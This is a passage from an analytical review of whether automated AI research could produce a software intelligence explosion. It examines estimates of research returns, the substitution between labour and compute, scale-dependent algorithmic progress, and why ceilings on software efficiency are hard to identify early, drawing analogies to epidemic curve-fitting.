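| Growth of efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 45% |
| Growth of research labour | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 11% |
| Growth of the time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | 0% |
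| Software's share of horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 1% |
| Pareto index of task lengths | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 2% |
| Substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 2% |

Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Capability returns had a median of 2.01 and a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of draws.

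The rate of efficiency progress matters most. None of the draws in its slowest fifth produced an explosion, but 85% of those in its fastest fifth did. Learning the other five inputs together would remove only 24% of the variance, about half as much as learning this one. (What remains depends on combinations of inputs.)

The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, and he warns that it is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. Because the median efficiency return is so close to 1 and capability returns are usually higher, the share was bound to be near one half, and fairly small changes to the inputs would change it a lot.

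As Tadepalli acknowledges, the model also leaves out the compute that experiments need, and includes only the compute that runs the AI researchers. With Ho and Whitfill's Cobb–Douglas adjustment for experimental compute, efficiency returns would have to exceed 3, and at most about 1% of the draws would meet that threshold. Whether experimental compute limits research could therefore change the answer more than any of the six inputs.

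The central estimate of 3.45 for the capability returns is also uncertain. The Pareto index comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, none of which took people more than 18.5 hours. Fitting the index to all tasks longer than one hour lowers it to 0.52 and the returns to about 1.4. The value of σ comes from another economic model, and Tadepalli says no direct estimate exists.

### How fast has software really improved?

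Tadepalli's rate of efficiency progress combines four estimates, which range from 0.09 to 1.17 log points a year:

- The highest, 1.17, comes from the falling price of running open models that reach a given score on graduate-level science questions, after an adjustment for cheaper hardware.
- Training data for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 give 0.99.
- Image classification gives 0.92.
- The lowest, 0.09, comes from retraining old model designs with and without particular innovations, and counts only gains that do not depend on the scale of training.

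Tadepalli gives the price-based rate half the weight and each of the other three a sixth. Used individually, the four rates would produce efficiency returns of 1.36, 1.15, 1.07 and 0.10.

The simulation understates this disagreement. Its 95% range for efficiency progress, 0.42 to 2.02, excludes 0.09 by a wide margin because Tadepalli set the width by averaging the uncertainty within each source and ignored the differences between sources. Part of the gap comes from differences in definition, because a measure that includes scale-dependent gains could make r too high for a world with fixed compute.

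Most earlier estimates of r measure training efficiency, and Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether research is equally effective at making trained systems cheaper to run. Measures of training efficiency also usually omit improvements made after the main training run, which makes r too low, possibly by a lot. OpenAI's inputs would give an r of about 2.4 instead of 0.96 if 1.1 log points were replaced with the low end of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's estimate, which includes such improvements.

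Prices reflect running costs more directly, but they can exaggerate progress. The price of a given level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test. Some of that fall comes from cheaper chips and lower profit margins. Companies also use extra training compute to make models cheaper to run, for example by training a small model to imitate a large one. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting the compute for running a model tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. A laboratory with a fixed supply of chips could not keep increasing its training compute like this, so an estimate of r that includes these savings is too high to apply to a software intelligence explosion.

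Better training data can also make estimates of r too high. When a company pays experts to write solutions, it gets a better model from the same amount of computing, but neither its staff numbers nor its computing bill includes the purchase, so the gain looks like a result of research. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. AI systems could make up some of the shortage by filtering data and writing new problems. In mathematics and programming, they can also learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the results, but in biology they may have to wait for slow and costly experiments.

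### How much research went into it?

Errors in measuring research effort are at least as serious. Counting the papers in one field leaves out ideas that came from another, such as the residual connections in language models, which are shortcuts between a network's layers that were first used in computer vision. Estimates based on a company's own accounts leave out academic research. Ho and Whitfill think that academic staff and computing power probably grew more slowly than the companies' did. If so, total research effort also grew more slowly than OpenAI's, and r is higher than an estimate based on OpenAI's accounts.

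But they add that outside ideas may be less useful because nobody knows whether those ideas work at the scale of the largest models. The direction of the error also depends on how outside research helps. If outside research made the companies' own researchers more productive every year, the estimate of r would be too high.

A company's total headcount also includes salespeople and lawyers, whose numbers probably grew faster than the research staff after ChatGPT gave OpenAI a mass market. If so, research labour grew by less than 0.85 log points a year, and the estimate of r is again too low. New hires may also be less productive than existing staff, which would have the same effect.

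The possible error is large. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by about 23% a year, or 0.21 log points. Dividing by 0.21 instead of 0.86 raises the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 4.4. His range for growth in research labour starts at 0.64, so it excludes this possibility. If the range started at 0.21, with the same kind of distribution, uncertainty about labour would contribute more to the spread of efficiency returns than uncertainty about efficiency progress. His conclusion that efficiency progress is the most valuable thing to measure therefore depends on measuring effort by staff at the leading companies.

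Spending on compute has the opposite bias, because a dollar buys more computing power each year. Tadepalli cites a figure of 1.3-fold a year for this improvement. At that rate, OpenAI's spending growth of 1.3 log points a year means its computing power grew by almost 1.6. Using computing power instead of spending lowers r from 0.96 to 0.83.

Finally, estimates often measure research inputs and software progress over different periods. Ho and Whitfill's calculation from OpenAI's accounts uses inputs from 2022 to 2025, but its rate of efficiency progress is close to the average for 2012 to 2023. If software progress was faster in 2022 to 2025 than that average, the calculation makes r too low, because it divides an older, slower rate of progress by the fast growth of recent inputs.

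These errors don't predictably cancel. Several of them could move r by more than the distance between a typical estimate and 1, so we can't tell from any of the estimates whether the true value is above or below 1. The estimates are better evidence against extreme values, because an r of 0.1 would require almost all measured efficiency progress to depend on scale, and an r of 10 would require several large errors in the same direction.

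### Measuring the feedback without r

Cunningham and colleagues also made a first attempt at the direct measurement they recommend. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. *TasteVal* (2026), a study comparing how well AI systems and human experts choose experiments, reports their finding that progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research effort by more than 0.154 log points. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual increase at about 0.09, well below that threshold, using reports of how much AI speeds up research.

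METR (2026), which shares two authors with the paper, describes these numbers as "very loose" and a first draft. It identifies the effect of capability on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain part of the calculation. The estimate also leaves out improvements in research taste.

*TasteVal* suggests that this omission could change the answer. As AI systems got better at choosing experiments, the value they got from a given amount of experimental compute doubled every 4.6 points on the index. If AI systems direct all the experiments, this contributes 0.151 log points per index point, almost enough to reach the threshold on its own. Progress in a fully automated laboratory would then sustain itself if the return to researcher quality, which measures how much better researchers raise output, exceeded about 0.21. *TasteVal* cites a range of 0.15 to 0.3, so it again leaves open whether progress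 would sustain itself.

When the AI Futures Project's model uses the same measurement, better research taste alone produces an explosion in 88% of simulations, up from 51%. Both calculations assume that taste keeps improving at the measured rate throughout the forecast, including at capability levels no existing system has reached.

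## Can past spending show how tightly compute would limit automated research?

Forecasters could not predict the speed of automated research from r alone, even if they knew its exact value, because a fixed supply of compute might slow the research. How much it would slow depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Laboratories already buy both, so their spending contains evidence about σ, but mostly for small changes in the mix, and full automation would change the mix by a very large amount.

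### The slope and the curve

If a laboratory spends its research budget efficiently, a small percentage increase in labour raises research effort by s times that percentage, where s is labour's share of the spending. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives a compute share of two thirds, so s is one third and 1% more labour would raise research effort by a third of a percent.

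That is the slope of the curve at today's mix. With compute fixed, σ determines how the slope changes as labour grows:

ds/d ln L = s(1−s) · (σ−1)/σ

One year's spending gives s but says nothing about σ. The table shows research effort relative to today's level for four values of σ.

| σ | 10% more labour | Twice the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.031 | 1.20 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
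| 0.8 | 1.032 | 1.24 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 1.032 | 1.26 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.033 | 1.30 | 126 | no limit |

All four rows match today's spending shares exactly. A laboratory that hired 10% more researchers still could not tell which row described it. With a thousand times the labour, however, research effort in the last row is more than 80 times as high as in the first.

Even the slope's accuracy depends on the laboratory's judgement. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a firm misjudges its inputs, its spending shares reflect what it believes about them. A laboratory that can't hire as fast as it would like also spends less on labour than labour is worth to it.

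Changes in the shares over time are more informative. If labour doubled relative to compute, and prices adjusted so that laboratories chose the new mix, labour's share of spending would fall from 33% to 20% with σ at 0.5, stay at 33% with σ at 1, and rise to 41% with σ at 2. An analyst could therefore estimate σ by comparing years or firms with different mixes, if nothing else about research differed between them.

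### Four laboratories, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu tried this with 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, from 2014 to 2024. Their first regression comes straight from cost minimisation:

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

Here w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of computing. Each firm has its own constant, so lasting differences between firms don't affect the result.

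Whitfill and Wu had to guess at much of their data. Headcounts came from a business database and include staff who do no research. Wages came from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They priced compute at the rental rates of the chips each firm was probably using. Their only record of research compute was a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every firm in every year.

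The regression gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which rises to 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the laboratories responded by raising compute per employee more than in proportion. If that reflects how research works, labour and compute are good substitutes, so compute would not cap automated research.

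But an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. If researchers must test ideas at close to the scale of the largest models, the scarce input is the number of near-frontier experiments, and each of these gets more expensive as the models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced K in the formula with

E = x · K/T

where T is training compute and x, a constant, allows for learning from smaller runs. This adds ln T to the regression. The estimate of σ dropped to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for data errors. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour without extra experiments adds nothing.

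The same history can support both answers, as an invented example shows. Over some period, computing becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same. A laboratory triples its staff and buys 300 times as much compute, both for research and for its largest training run.

| Scarce input | Amount per employee | Price relative to wages | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | up 100-fold | down 10-fold | 2 |
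| Near-frontier experiments | down 3-fold | up 30-fold | 0.32 |

In the first row, the laboratory readily took up a cheaper input. In the second, it barely cut back after a steep price rise, which is how a buyer behaves when it has no substitute.

The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute affects the two regressions differently. In the raw-compute version, if the true ratio is constant but not a third, the estimate of 2.58 doesn't change, because the regression's constant absorbs the error. If the ratio rose as compute got cheaper, 2.58 is too low, and if it fell, 2.58 is too high. The true ratio could well be far from a third. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, which would make the ratio nine, though the two figures probably draw the line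 between research and training in different places.

The assumption is much more damaging for the near-frontier version. If K is always a third of T, the number of experiments never changes, so the data cannot show how laboratories adjusted it when the price rose. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression. Once it cancels, the regression relates staff numbers to relative prices at a given level of training compute. The −0.10 means only that staff numbers were about 0.1% higher when relative wages were 1% higher. The regression accounts for 98% of the variation in compute per employee, but much of that fit comes from having training compute on both sides. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be "badly wrong" if the fraction has changed.

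The two estimates changed to 1.49 and −0.77 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 2.30 and −0.01 when they used only DeepMind's data. A different way of calculating compute prices lowered the raw-compute estimate to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar, but a σ of 2.58 implies no cap on research effort, whereas a σ of 0.89 is below 1 and, with two thirds of the weight on compute, would cap research effort at a little under 30 times today's level.

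Whitfill and Wu note that the data for raw compute are better. But if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate, and it changed enormously. That is good evidence that the first regression leaves something out, but it isn't evidence that training compute is the right variable to add.

### Why more years of accounts would not help

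Economists have met this problem before. Let B be the amount of useful experimenting that one unit of compute buys. Research effort then depends on B·K and L, and cost minimisation gives

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + (σ−1) · ln B + constant

Nobody observes B, and for any σ other than 1, some path of B over time makes this equation fit every year perfectly. An analyst can therefore choose almost any σ and attribute whatever it leaves unexplained to changes in how useful compute was.

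Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved a general form of this result in 1978. Economists call a change in technology *biased* if it makes one input more useful relative to another. The same record is compatible with "an arbitrary elasticity or bias", according to a line from the proof that Stewart and Li quote in *Are Factor Biases and Substitution Identifiable?*. The theorem applies even when the records of a single economy's inputs, output and prices are complete and perfectly accurate, so keeping better records would not solve the problem.

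Whitfill and Wu's first regression in effect holds B constant, and their second makes it fall in exact proportion to the growth of training runs. Other assumptions about B are just as easy to defend. In the invented example, the implied σ would be 1.33 if better algorithms had cut the compute per experiment 100-fold and experiments had not needed to grow.

One approach is to restrict how B can move. When studies of national economies do this, usually by assuming that the bias is zero or constant, their estimates of σ range from 0.5 to 1.5, according to *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014). Stewart and Li tried a more flexible version, which lets the efficiency of capital and of labour each follow its own smooth curve. Others had reported success with it on American and European data, but with Canadian accounts for 1961 to 2012, Stewart and Li found several competing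 solutions and could not determine σ or the bias well. Their half-century of consistent official statistics was far better data than 27 observations in which one of the main variables is an assumed fraction of another.

The alternative is to use price changes unrelated to B. Whitfill and Wu used local wages for skilled workers as an instrument, reasoning that pay in a city affects what a laboratory must offer but not how AI research works. This gave a σ of 2.77 for raw compute and 0.13 for near-frontier experiments. If local wages had moved independently of the size of training runs, adding training compute to the regression would have changed σ little. The large gap between the two estimates suggests that wages and training runs rose together, in which case the instrument doesn't solve the problem.

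### Borrowing a value from factories

Without a usable estimate from AI, researchers turned to other industries. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* had already warned that experiments probably drive much of the progress in AI efficiency, and that better software might not make them much cheaper. The σ of 0.7 in the later Epoch post came from Oberfield and Raval.

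Where that number comes from matters for how far it can travel. Oberfield and Raval found that σ within an average American factory was only about 0.5. For manufacturing as a whole it was 0.71 in 1987, because when wages rise, factories that rely on machinery also win customers from those that rely on labour. Their simplest formula is

σ_total = (1−χ) · σ_plant + χ · ε

where χ, between 0 and 1, measures how much factories differ in their mix of inputs, and ε measures how readily customers switch between their products. The total stayed between 0.67 and 0.75 from 1972 to 2007, but in India, where factories differ more, it was 1.11.

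Something similar could happen in AI research, where some lines of work need much more compute than others. Forethought argues that AI can improve by several routes, such as better tools around a finished model, data that AI systems generate themselves, or better-designed experiments, and that compute is a bottleneck only if it limits all of them. Research could then have a high σ overall even if each line of work has a low one. This requires a high ε, meaning that progress on one route can make up for a lack of progress on another. If a better system needs advances in data, architecture and training methods together, moving all the AI researchers to the route that needs the least compute would soon stop helping.

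Oberfield and Raval describe their estimate of 0.7 as a long-run elasticity, but it holds the available technology fixed. It therefore doesn't account for Forethought's point that firms may invent methods to suit a new mix of inputs.

Forethought also argues from the speed limit that σ implies. With equal weights on labour and compute, published estimates of σ for other industries, from about 0.45 to 0.87, cap software progress at about 2 to 100 times today's pace. Given how much compute abundant labour could save, Forethought considers a cap below 10 times implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. It concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

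The conclusion depends on how much weight compute gets. If it gets two thirds, a σ of 0.83 caps research effort at less than 8 times today's level, and raising the cap to 30 times requires a σ of 0.89. Someone who shares Forethought's intuition about speed should therefore put σ even closer to 1. But that intuition comes from reasoning and conversations with researchers. Nobody has observed a laboratory with unlimited labour, so, as Forethought acknowledges, a sceptic can accept the low cap without contradicting any evidence.

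Factory data also can't show what happens when workers become more capable. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher in the field were as good as the best. If so, a low σ for headcount would not rule out large gains from better researchers, though eight guesses are a weak basis for a forecast.

Forethought credits Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, with an extreme case in which AI workers are so numerous that they can do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and need no computer for the experiment. Thought could then replace compute completely, so a σ below 1 can't be right at every scale. In practice this wouldn't save compute, because the AI workers also run on chips and would use far more computing than the experiment itself.

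### What the growth of compute since 2012 suggests

Critics of the bottleneck view also cite the field's history. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by roughly eight orders of magnitude, and research labour by perhaps three or four. If σ were 0.7 and B constant, compute would have become abundant relative to labour, and its share of spending would have fallen sharply. A laboratory that now spends two dollars on compute for every dollar on labour would have spent about a hundred dollars on compute for every dollar on labour in 2012. No such decline has happened, and between 2022 and 2025 OpenAI's spending on compute grew faster than its staff.

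This is a strong argument against combining a low σ with raw compute as the input. It is much weaker when the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, because that number has not grown by powers of ten. Forethought believes it has fallen, since the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute. Forethought argues that progress should have slowed over the decade if those experiments were a bottleneck.

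How much research effort should have grown depends on which input was scarce at the start. Suppose σ is 0.7, the number of near-frontier experiments halved, and labour grew 100-fold. If experiments had two thirds of the weight at the start, research effort rose by only 15%, hardly enough to offset ideas getting harder to find. If they had one third of the weight, it rose more than fourfold. No record from 2012 shows what the weight was.

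Critics also object by imagining a laboratory with OpenAI's chips but researchers who think a tenth as fast. It would presumably make much slower progress. The critics say it would be an odd coincidence if research needed exactly today's amount of human thought and gained little from any more. With σ at 0.5 and two thirds of the weight on compute, cutting labour to a tenth would reduce research effort by three quarters, while raising labour a thousandfold would increase research effort by only half.

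But we would expect this coincidence if labour and compute work only in combination. A sensible laboratory would then buy them in roughly the proportion that research needs, and adding more of just one would achieve little. The objection does count against the idea that compute was already the only thing that mattered, because laboratories would then not compete so hard for good researchers.

If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and staff twofold, compute per researcher rises a thousandfold in about eight to ten years. An automated laboratory with a thousand times the labour and no new chips would therefore return to a ratio of compute to labour that the field had in the mid-2010s. Progress was rapid then, perhaps because the ideas were easier and frontier models were small enough for many groups to experiment at full scale. The record can't separate these explanations because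 labour and compute grew together over the past decade.

### Do better algorithms make experiments cheaper?

If better algorithms reduce the compute that each experiment needs, the same hardware can run more experiments. In the most favourable case, doubling A doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments they can run. Research effort then doubles whatever the value of σ, and progress accelerates whenever r is greater than 1.

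The gains may be smaller for experiments than for labour. Suppose each 1% rise in A increases the number of experiments by only κ%, with κ between 0 and 1. If σ is below 1, experiments eventually become the scarce input, and the condition for lasting acceleration is

κ · r > 1

With κ at 0.5, r has to exceed 2, and with κ at 0 no finite r is enough. In this version of the model, a forecaster needs to know κ more than σ. Existing data on efficiency don't measure κ directly, because most experiments are training runs, while an AI workforce depends on how much compute a finished system needs to run.

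If useful experiments have to stay close to the frontier, κ is zero. Whitfill and Wu observe that better algorithms then make the experiments and the largest training run more powerful in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. A laboratory could avoid this limit by working on systems of a fixed capability, which take less and less compute to train, or by learning to predict the results of large runs from ever smaller ones.

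Researchers can test how well small runs predict large ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM design that it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. At the scale of the leading models of 2017, they estimate that it needed about 77 times as much. A laboratory that compared the two designs only in very small runs would have noticed an improvement but badly underestimated its size at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues add that some valuable methods might even look worse than existing ones at small scale. Still, the transformer's advantage grew along a fairly regular curve, so researchers could have extrapolated it from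 measurements at several small scales.

### When the improvements themselves need compute

The transformer example suggests a second way fixed compute could slow AI progress. Even if automated researchers can test as many ideas as they like, the best ones may help only in training runs too large for the laboratory's compute.

An earlier analysis estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which innovations were responsible. They trained small transformers, each with one modern component replaced by its older equivalent, and measured how much extra compute the older version needed. Most changes reduced compute by less than a factor of two, and all the tested components together reduced it by less than a factor of ten. Even with published estimates added for innovations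 they did not test, such as better data, the total was below 100-fold at small scale.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and extrapolated the results to the scale of 2023. At that scale, the switch to early transformers accounted for a 352-fold gain. A better split of compute between model size and training data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and improvements that work equally well at every scale contributed only 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,400, compared with 22,000 in the earlier analysis. Measured in logarithms, 88% of the reconstructed gains depend on scale.

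The 88% figure is less certain than the broader finding that the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gains. That finding held when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two curves by 25% either way. But the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated over several powers of ten, and a better-tuned LSTM might have kept up for longer. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out the reinforcement learning and reasoning methods behind much of the progress since then.

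Scale dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use the same refinement, which halves the compute needed at any scale. Compared with LSTMs of the same size, efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year, even though only the size of the training runs changes during the series. Compared with ordinary transformers, efficiency doesn't grow at all after the initial doubling.

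For takeoff models, Cunningham and colleagues express the difference in two equations for AI capability, C:

C = A · T

C = min(A, T) · T

The first is the standard assumption that better algorithms multiply the value of any amount of training compute. The second is an extreme case in which algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. Suppose training compute triples every year and C rises ninefold. At least three different situations would produce that record.

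| Situation | C while compute triples | C after compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| C = A·T, and A triples | ninefold a year | rises as fast as A |
| C = min(A, T)·T, with A below T and tripling | ninefold a year | rises with A until A reaches T, then stops |
| C = min(A, T)·T, with A above T | ninefold a year | stops at once |

Analysts usually calculate software efficiency by dividing capability by compute. In all three situations, they would find that efficiency triples each year. In the third, this apparent progress comes entirely from larger training runs, but dividing it by the growth of research effort would still give a plausible value for r.

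The second situation is harder to recognise because it is identical to the first until software reaches the limit. In reality, the limit could be at any multiple of T, not just where A equals T. A record that ends before software reaches the limit shows only that some room remains. That room might allow software to improve twofold or a millionfold after compute stopped growing.

Cunningham and colleagues regard the scale dependence of past progress as established, but they offer an explanation under which it would matter much less. Laboratories expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would benefit from it and had little reason to look for methods suited to a fixed amount. They also could not have tested methods that need far more compute than anyone had. If the amount of hardware stopped growing, automated researchers would have a strong reason to look for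 ways to get more out of small training runs, as some academic groups already do.

If this explanation is right, the past record reflects what laboratories wanted as well as what was possible, which makes σ even harder to estimate. Separating substitution from bias requires price changes unrelated to the bias, but if cheap compute led researchers to invent methods that use a lot of it, the price changes caused the bias.

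One figure suggests that progress at a fixed scale can be fast when people aim for it. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen 700-fold by 2026, which they attribute to better algorithms. That is about 2.5-fold a year at a scale that is now tiny, compared with the 1.5-fold a year they take from Gundlach and colleagues for small-scale progress up to 2023. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because training time also falls when engineers write code that uses the chips more fully, and GPT-2 was much larger than the models in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. The people who sped up the training could also borrow methods from laboratories whose compute was still growing. If hardware were fixed everywhere, there would eventually be no new methods of this kind to borrow.

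## Can the ceiling on software efficiency be estimated before progress nears it?

A forecaster who knew r and σ exactly would still need to know how much more efficient software can become. Past growth data can be used to estimate that ceiling only if the ceiling already slows growth. Whether it does depends on how progress slows as efficiency rises toward the ceiling, which nobody has observed.

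### Two ways to slow down

A ceiling enters Jones's equation as a braking factor, H:

g_A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β) · H(A)

H is close to 1 far below the ceiling and reaches 0 at the ceiling, A_max. Set today's efficiency to 1 and suppose that, without the brake, growth would be constant. Two simple choices for H are

linear: H = 1 − A/A_max

logarithmic: H = 1 − ln A/ln A_max

With a linear brake, efficiency follows a logistic curve. If the ceiling is a million times today's level, it lowers today's growth rate by one part in a million. If efficiency starts out tripling each year, the growth rate stays within 1% of its starting value for more than eight years, then falls to half that value about four years later. Years of steady growth are therefore not evidence that the ceiling is many years away.

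The logarithmic brake slows growth from the start. If efficiency initially triples each year, the growth rate falls each year by about 4% of its starting value when the ceiling is 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) away, and by about 8% when it is 6 orders away. Forethought's ceiling acts as a logarithmic brake because r falls by an equal amount with each doubling, and the pace of progress is proportional to r when research effort grows steadily.

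A yearly decline of 4% or 8% would be hard to measure, because published rates of software progress range from threefold to tenfold a year. An error that stayed the same every year would do little harm, since only the change in growth matters. But if each annual growth figure had an independent error of 20%, the trends for the two ceilings would still differ by only about one standard error after ten years, even if the analyst already knew that the brake was logarithmic.

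The choice of brake can also matter as much as the height of the ceiling. If the ceiling is 12 orders of magnitude away, r is 1.2, λ is 0.6 and there is no compute bottleneck, progress after full automation stops accelerating after 2 orders of magnitude in Forethought's version and after about 11 with the linear brake.

### Curves that have already levelled off

Epidemics offer many examples of growth that ran its course, and epidemiologists often fit them with

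dC/dt = k · C^p · (1 − C/C_max)

where C is the cumulative number of cases and C_max the final number. With research effort held steady, Jones's equation with a linear brake has exactly this form, and p corresponds to 1−β. Liyanage, Chowell and colleagues (2025), in *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting*, showed that perfect data on new cases would determine every parameter, including C_max. In this model, then, the ceiling is identifiable.

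With realistic data, an epidemic's final size, C_max, is hard to estimate for most of the epidemic. Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, simulated an epidemic with a known final size of 20,000, made 500 noisy versions of its record, and fitted the equation to progressively longer stretches of each. C_max was the hardest parameter to estimate, and data from before the peak in new cases did little to narrow it down. In the noisier simulations, the uncertainty could even increase as the epidemic began to slow. It dropped sharply once the record included data from after the peak. Early growth in this epidemic was nearly exponential, which puts the peak at about half the final size. Software at the equivalent point would be at about half its efficiency ceiling, with about one doubling left.

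More observations of the early phase are a poor substitute for later ones, because a few points spread along the whole curve are better than many at one end (Cook, 2025, *Trying to fit a logistic curve*). Early experiments don't help much either. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) finds that experiments that temporarily change the ceiling are less informative early in the growth process, because the ceiling then has little effect.

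All of this assumes that the analyst has the right equation. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where H stays at exactly 1 until growth reaches half the ceiling. Growth up to that point is the same whatever the ceiling is, so even infinitely many perfect observations from that period could not distinguish one ceiling from another. Early data can therefore identify the ceiling only if we assume a form for the brake, and we can't test that assumption with those data.

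Their simulated epidemics show how this could happen. In each, a tenth of the population differs from the rest in immunity and incubation period. Two epidemics with very different values for these traits produce the same case numbers for 18 days and then diverge widely. The same might happen in AI research if the improvements found so far are unlike the ones that remain. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a January 2026 post, calls the evidence on diminishing returns available before takeoff "relatively weak" for a similar reason, because current progress is little guide to how hard it is to find more advanced ideas that nobody has yet looked for.

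Forecasters have repeatedly predicted ceilings that were too low. Sandberg and colleagues describe decades of predictions that world oil production was about to peak, many of them based on fitted curves, while production kept rising. A July 2020 paper used a logistic model to predict a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections, and by September 2021 the count was at least ten times that. Before growth reaches half its ceiling, fitted curves tend to put the ceiling at about twice the current level, wherever the true ceiling is. An analyst who fitted a logistic curve to AI software efficiency every year could therefore conclude each time that one doubling was left.

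### What an early slowdown would mean

Suppose research effort is constant, software efficiency has been tripling each year, and growth then falls by 7–8% within a year. At least three models fit this pattern. The table gives the efficiency each model predicts, relative to the start.

| Model | After 5 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear brake, ceiling at 26 | 24 | 26 | 26 |
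| Logarithmic brake, ceiling at 1 million | 93 | 60,000 | 770,000 |
| No ceiling, β = 0.07 | 102 | 510,000 | 4 billion |

A few more years of data would confirm or rule out the linear brake with such a low ceiling. The other two models differ by only about 10% after five years, although only one of them has a ceiling. In the third model, which has no ceiling, growth slows only because ideas get harder to find.

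The resemblance is easy to explain. If rising difficulty and a logarithmic brake both operate, a 1% rise in A lowers its growth rate by

β + 1/ln(A_max/A) percent

A ceiling 6 orders of magnitude away adds 0.07 to β, and one 12 orders away adds 0.04. Erdil and colleagues estimated β at about 0.48 for computer chess, so a ceiling 6 orders away would account for less than a sixth of that. To tell the two ceilings apart, an analyst would have to know the rest of β to within a few hundredths, but a growth record gives only the total. Research effort also rises in real records, so the analyst would need an accurate λ too.

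Spain's first COVID-19 wave shows how misleading a bend in a growth curve can be. By late March 2020, confinement had visibly slowed the growth in active cases. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted a model to the data up to 29 March and found only a 26% chance that the measures then in force would bring infections to a peak rather than merely slow their exponential growth. The peak came about three weeks later, after the government had tightened the rules. A wide range of futures remained possible even when Castro and colleagues fitted the model to complete, error-free simulated data, so bad data was not the only source of uncertainty.

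### A comparison with human learning

The January 2026 post suggests looking for evidence, for instance in neuroscience, that much better algorithms exist. Forethought starts from the same idea and estimates that the first AI system able to automate AI research would be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude below the limits of training efficiency.

The first step compares how efficiently that system and a person learn. Forethought assumes that a human lifetime of learning uses about 10^24 arithmetic operations and that training the AI system uses 10^28. It also assumes that the trained system performs as well as a human expert with the same computing power. The system would therefore learn 4 orders of magnitude less efficiently than a person. Forethought widens this estimate to a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

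The second step lists ways in which learning could be more efficient than it is in people:

| Source of improvement | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| More data relative to the size of the network | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3 to 10 times |
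| Better learning methods than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low ends gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ends gives about 14. Forethought considered 14 extreme and suspected double-counting, so it lowered the high end to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 orders from the first step gives a final range of about 6 to 16.

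The first step has the better foundation because human learners exist, but both of its numbers are rough. The figure of 10^24 operations assumes that a brain performs about 10^15 a second for thirty years, or about a billion seconds, and nobody can count a brain's operations directly. If the true figure were 100 times higher, the gap would shrink by two orders of magnitude. The 10^28 is a placeholder that a laboratory could replace with the real number once it had such a system. Forethought also notes that evolution developed the brain's hardware and software together, while chips have their own constraints, such as limited memory access. Human learning shows that some physical device can learn this efficiently, which is strong evidence of room for improvement but doesn't prove that software on existing chips could do the same.

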